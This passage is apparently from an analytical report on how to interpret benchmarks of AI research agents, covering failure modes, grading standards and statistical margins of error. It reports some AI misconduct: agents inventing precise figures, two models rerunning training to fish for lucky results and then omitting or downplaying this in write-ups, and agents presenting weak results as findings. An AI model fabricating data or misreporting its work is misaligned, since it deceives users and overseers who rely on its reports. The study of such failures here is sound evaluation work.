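Xie and colleagues also claim that strong and weak models fail in qualitatively different ways, but the best models may simply be better at reporting that a figure isn't available. Shares of failures always add up to 100%, so when a model invents fewer figures, every other kind of failure takes up a larger share, even if it happens just as often. If just over half of the five weaker models' invented figures disappeared and nothing else changed, their failures would have the shares in the last column of the table, which match those of the best models to within a percentage point.

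### What a reader of the answer would see

The causes of failure matter to developers, but a person who receives the answer sees only a number, its sources and perhaps some of the working. Some failures are obvious from these, but others look the same as correct answers.

Using a figure with the wrong definition is among the hardest mistakes to notice. To calculate BYD's gross profit per car, GPT-5.5 applied the car business's profit margin to the whole company's revenue, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the car business's revenue. A reader could catch the mistake only if the agent showed which revenue it had used.

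Using a figure from the wrong year is a similar error, because last year's figure is usually believable. Nicolaysen's test of Norwegian law is one of the few that count outdated answers separately. In that test, 6.5% of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 gave from memory were outdated.

Invented precision is easier to catch, because checking the cited source often exposes it. One DeepWeb-Bench cell called for a figure that the company doesn't publish. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave an exact number and cited an anonymous blog. Claude Opus 4.7 explained that the figure wasn't available, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range and described how it had made the estimate. All three had searched comparable sources, so Qwen's error was in how it handled a search that had found nothing reliable.

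The Qwen case is also the clearest documented example of relying on a poor source. More often, the agent uses a respectable secondary source whose number is correct, or was correct when the source copied it. The reader then has no reason to doubt the answer unless the original publisher has since revised the figure. EconWebArena's rule about domains would reject such an answer even when the number is correct, which is harsh but shows when an agent has relied on a secondary source.

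Sometimes the agent reaches the data but can't read it. In one *EconWebArena* task, o4-mini had to find the price of a barrel of US crude oil on March 10, 2025. It reached the EIA's website, tried several versions of the page and tried to use the agency's data service, but couldn't get the value from either the chart or the table. In another task, it needed the US money supply for February 1, 2025, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It opened the right page at step 2 and had switched to a table by step 6, but was still scrolling for the date at step 19. A person would have downloaded the file, and an agent that can run code could do the same, so this kind of failure should become rarer.

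Simple arithmetic slips are hard to document. DeepWeb-Bench groups them with wrong formulas and wrong inputs as incomplete derivations, and neither of its two published cases is purely an arithmetic slip. The clearest inconsistency is in the benchmark's own account of the BYD case, where Xie and colleagues put GPT-5.5's answer 34% below the reference. Applying the same margin to the larger revenue should have made the answer about 29% too high. If an agent lists its inputs, readers can find this kind of mistake without any research by repeating the calculation.

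An agent can also stop too early. In a 2023 test by Kinniment and colleagues, one decided to wait for Austria's election results instead of scrolling down to them. More recent agents have also kept going without making progress. When o4-mini was asked for the volume of trading on March 14, 2025, in one group of US shares, it was still going around the New York Stock Exchange's menus and search pages at step 28 of its 30. It also got stuck on the World Trade Organization's site, where it couldn't select the right indicator for Egypt's exports from a set of nested checkboxes.

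Persistence sometimes helps, though. The same agent took 23 steps to find the closing value of the CAC 40, the main French share index, compared with an average of nine for its successful tasks. A strict step limit would have made it fail this task.

Stopping early is riskier when the answer is a list than when it is a single number. A missing number is usually obvious, so the reader knows to look elsewhere, but a list with eight of ten countries looks complete unless the agent warns that it stopped early.

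## What a score shows about research competence

An agent that gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right will probably get about 80% of similar questions right, as long as the harness and search tool stay the same. Concluding that it can do research also requires assuming that research problems resemble the benchmark's questions, that right answers come from sound work, and that an agent able to find figures can also do the rest of a researcher's job.

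### Someone else chose the question

The people who write a benchmark have already decided what is worth finding out. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested whether models can make that decision themselves. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a research design to answer it. AI models and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with condensed papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which were which.

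GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have done better than Snyder on design. The graders still found most of the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. Choosing a good question and working out how to answer it therefore seem to be different skills, and a benchmark that supplies the question can't test whether a model can choose a good one.

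However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts can't agree, a benchmark has no reference answer to grade against, so it is reasonable to leave out choosing a research question. Many users also already have a question, like the one who needed small countries for a vaccination study.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent choose its own questions. All five runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near academic workshop standard. But a person set the research area in one or two sentences, and changes to those sentences during development coincided with large shifts in the topics. The reviewers also read only the finished papers.

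### An answer always exists

On most benchmarks, an agent can safely assume that the answer exists and keep searching until it finds something that fits the question, but in real research the data may never have been collected. A user who asks for the US unemployment rate in October 2025 needs to know that there isn't one. Unlike most benchmarks, DeepWeb-Bench includes such cases, and the agents tested on it often invented an exact figure.

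Benchmarks can easily add questions that have no answer, because "not available" is as simple to grade as a number. But an overall score can hide how an agent handles these questions. If they make up 10% of the test, an agent that always gives an answer can still score 90%. Testers should report how often the agent made up an answer when there was none, and how often it gave up when there was one.

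### Only the result counts

Bad work can go unnoticed in a finished product. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), the researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 agent-written papers they examined. Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

A correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess when it is a precise number. An agent can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly about half the time, but it is very unlikely to guess that Austria's 2022 election had 4,056,729 valid votes. Guesses succeed more often when the scoring accepts a wide range of numbers or when there are few possible answers.

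A short answer also leaves an agent little room to oversell its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two models that had to invent a better way to train AI. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance made their methods look better. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. The researchers found the problem by checking the results, which is a good reason to grade something other than the agent's own account.

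### Facts without an analysis

An agent can collect correct figures without working out what they mean. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a report on an oil and gas producer that lists its output, reserves and costs but never compares the company with its competitors or considers whether its advantage will last. A benchmark with short answers would give full credit for the figures and couldn't detect the missing analysis.

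Graders can score the analysis, but the score depends heavily on whose idea of a good analysis they use. Wang and colleagues collected the questions that analysts typically address in 99 types of financial report. The typical expert report covered only about half the questions for its type. When the researchers graded AI agents only on the questions in one expert's report, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points, and about one in five pairs of agents changed order (Kendall's tau was 0.60).

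Numbers with a clear definition don't have this problem, and they are much easier to grade. A lot of research also requires finding them. An agent needs a country's population to calculate its hospital beds per person, but it may find the population and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. A low score is therefore better evidence that an agent can't do such research than a high score is that it can, unless the harness caused the failures.

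### Results on broader work

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Each task came with two to four files, so the agents had to analyze supplied data as well as search. The files contained deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicted the main text or an average that had to be weighted. For example, if a company buys 900 parts at €10 and 100 at €20, the average price is €11, not €15.

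Former consultants checked each response against about 15 requirements specific to the task and scored it from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, such as data accuracy and reasoning quality. To be accepted, a response had to meet at least 80% of the requirements and earn at least 13 of the 15 possible points on the criteria, with no zeros.

| Agent | Responses accepted | Requirements met | Responses with a zero |
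|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-deep-research | 15.7% | 60.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9% | 48.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 58.2% | 30.0% |

The acceptance rates are effectively tied, since they correspond to 11, 9 and 9 responses. On 45 of the tasks, no agent succeeded. The main results don't include human consultants, so it is unclear how many of their responses would have met the same standard.

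Some failures involved the skills that a test of derived numbers measures. An AI classifier read the graders' comments and found errors that spread through a calculation in 37 of o3's 70 responses and 38 of Claude's. These labels are rough, since a simpler classifier often gave different ones, but they suggest that arithmetic and careful reading still limited these agents on broader work.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with information once they have found it. Its 110 tasks require an agent to search the live web and turn what it finds into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task is to make a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds, with a source and a picture on each main slide. The researchers estimate that the tasks take people more than two hours on average.

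The best system, Perplexity's Comet browser running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed only three tasks (2.7%) without a mistake, though it passed an average of 64.7% of the steps in each task. Finishing about 25 steps without a mistake is a very strict standard. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each step would complete only 47% of such tasks if its errors were independent. Some of the recorded mistakes may also be grading errors, because the automated verdicts matched an expert's in only 82 of 100 cases.

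Partial scores can be too generous. One slide deck passed 59% of its steps even though the slides were too messy to use.

The evidence that the hard part comes after search is mixed. Comet passed about two-thirds of the checks on retrieved information, close to its average for all steps. Those checks test whether the right values are in the finished file, so a failure could mean that the agent didn't find a value or that it found the value but left it out.

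### Agents on open-ended research

Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method, then compared the results with those of a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method produced no gain.

Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. But the test covers only one discovery, and it doesn't measure web research because the agents had no internet access.

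In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, web access, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

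The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, and their proposed approaches were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Their own AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

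These are failures to judge evidence and to recognize when the work is finished. Questions with short answers barely test those abilities. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are still very few, since an agent that could succeed on half of such projects would fail at both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for their views on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study.

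Results on everyday office research are better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks from their own workplace, such as planning a research project and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those newer models met the standard for Epoch's employees.

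### What differs besides the task

These studies differ from BrowseComp in more than whether they test search or research, so comparing their results with scores of around 90% on BrowseComp doesn't show that agents can search but can't do research.

| Test | Models | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 5 and others | 1,266 | One short answer is right | 90.8% |
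| Asthana and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and two others | 70 | Experts accept the response | 15.7% |
| Gill and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and others | 110 | Every step is right | 2.7% |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | 1 | The method matches a human one | 15% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | The original authors accept the paper | none accepted |

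The age of the models explains little of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, but the consultants accepted only 12.9% of its responses.

The standard for success explains much more of the gap. A BrowseComp answer has to pass one check, while a consulting response has to pass most of 15 checks and also satisfy an expert. Claude met 48.6% of the individual requirements, so comparing single checks shrinks the gap from 71 points to 35.

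File access may explain some of the rest. The AI classifier found that Claude hadn't read the supplied files in 27 of its 70 responses, compared with three for o3 and four for Gemini. If the harness was at fault, those responses are weak evidence about Claude's ability as a consultant.

A fair comparison between finding figures and using them in research would keep the model, harness, time limit and subject the same. For example, testers could ask an agent for ten figures about small countries' vaccination programs, and separately for a memo that needs the same ten figures. If the agent got the figures right but wrote a poor memo, the problem would be in its analysis or writing.

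### Do agents with better scores write better reports?

The most direct test would score many agents on both short answers and reports, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. No such study appears to exist for questions about statistics and dates. The closest evidence comes from the first version of DR Tulu, an open research agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* and *DR Tulu SFT 8B* list scores for four versions of one small model, all on the same seven tests. Three of the tests have short answers, including SimpleQA. The other four require longer ones, such as answers to medical questions. These are the averages:

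| Version | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 26.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 47.5 | 31.9 |
| After training on examples | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| After further training with detailed marking schemes | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Better search tools raised the short-answer average by 21 points but lowered the long-answer average by five. The last stage of training added three points on short answers and 11 on long ones. Improvement on one type of answer therefore does not reliably predict equal improvement on the other.

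The correlation across the four versions is about 0.75, but four points are far too few to establish it. Even if the versions were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.76 to 0.99. If 30 independent agents showed the same correlation, the range would be about 0.53 to 0.87.

A larger study would also have to account for general improvement in models. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so their search and report scores would rise together even if better searching didn't improve the reports. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this problem.

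### Practice on the format

A developer can also raise a score by training an agent on questions like those in the benchmark. Late in 2026, Chen, Faria and colleagues showed in *DR Tulu 2* how much such training can raise the score of a model with only 4 billion parameters.

The researchers started with collections of documents on general topics, finance and science. An AI agent explored each collection and wrote questions, along with a way to check the answers. The researchers then stored web pages that an agent would be likely to look for, so that the model could practice on them. In training, the model attempted the questions, and the checks determined its reward.

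Training raised the model's average accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2% across the three fields. The finished model scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and 57.8% on FinSearchComp, a test of financial searches. It averaged 49.3 over ten benchmarks, less than a point behind a model nearly 100 times its size.

Some of this improvement probably reflects general skill. The model trained on stored pages but did as well on the live web as agents that had trained there. Training on science and finance also improved its scores on benchmarks outside those fields.

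However, scores on research benchmarks can't rule out that the model also learned habits specific to those benchmarks. Training with a weaker search tool made it search more persistently and raised its accuracy. Persistence helps any researcher, but it helps more reliably when every question has an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the paper on the first DR Tulu, argues that training on short, easily checked questions doesn't carry over to realistic long answers.

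Researchers could separate skill from practice by testing a model before and after training with questions that require the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Suppose training raises the model's benchmark score from 40% to 50%. If its score also rises by eight or nine points when it must present the same facts in a table or a memo, most of the improvement is general, whereas a rise of only one point would mean that most of it came from practice on the benchmark's format.

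Questions without an answer would be especially useful here, because a model that has learned to expect an answer may invent more figures than before, whereas learning to search better shouldn't make it worse at recognizing missing data. The researchers should also use questions that real users have asked, and publishers and subjects that weren't in the training data.

### How much of a score could be chance

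Even if a benchmark measures the right skill, a small number of questions gives only a rough estimate. If an agent gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Deep Research Bench has only about 11 tasks of each type. If an agent gets five of ten Derive Number tasks right, the 95% margin of error is 31 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anything from 19% to 81%. DeepSearchQA has 900 questions, so the margin for a score of 50% is only about 3 points.

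The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. *EconWebArena*'s 360 tasks, for example, include two variants of each original. An agent that finds one state's gasoline price on a government website will probably find another state's on the same site. If each original task has *m* versions, and the correlation between their results is *r*, the effective number of questions is:

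effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the 360 tasks include three versions of each question, and results on those versions have a correlation of 0.5, the tasks give only as much information as 180 independent ones. The margin of error for a score of 50% then grows from 5.2 to 7.3 percentage points. The real correlation could be higher or lower, and the benchmark's makers can estimate it from their results.

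Running the same questions again has a similar limitation. If testers run 90 questions ten times each, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 900 results give about as much information as running 164 different questions once each. Repeated runs measure an agent's consistency without showing how it would do on other questions.

In Gill and colleagues' study, 84 of Comet's 124 failures on one kind of check came from a single original task. Someone who counted each failure separately might conclude that the agent had a widespread problem with file structure, when most of the evidence came from one slide deck.

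When two agents answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions where their results differ. Suppose both score about 80% on 900 questions. The first agent is right and the second wrong on 60 questions, and the reverse is true on 40. The first agent leads by 2.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the lead is barely distinguishable from chance. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the margin to 3.7 points, and the lead would fall well within it.

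Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove errors in its reference answers or grading. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighboring agents in the top ten on a leading coding benchmark differed by less than the error in its tests. Hu suggests giving partial credit instead of only a pass or fail, because two agents with the same pass rate may differ greatly in how well they did each task. For numerical questions, testers could report how far off the wrong answers were.

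### What a reported score should state

Published scores often lack the details needed to interpret them. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Epoch AI had verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

A score can support a claim about research competence only if its report states:

1. **The questions:** who wrote them, what share are lookups or calculations, and how many have no answer.
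2. **The sample:** how many original questions there are, not counting variants or repeated runs, and the margin of error.
3. **The grading:** the tolerance, the rule for partial credit, and the estimated error rates of the reference answers and any model judge.
4. **The test conditions:** the model version, harness, search tool, limits, number of attempts and date.
5. **Prior exposure:** the score without tools, any leaked answers, and whether the developer trained the model on questions of the same form.
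6. **A human comparison:** what people with relevant experience scored with the same tools and time.
7. **Evidence from broader work:** how the same model and harness did on a task that required the agent to weigh evidence and explain what remained unknown.
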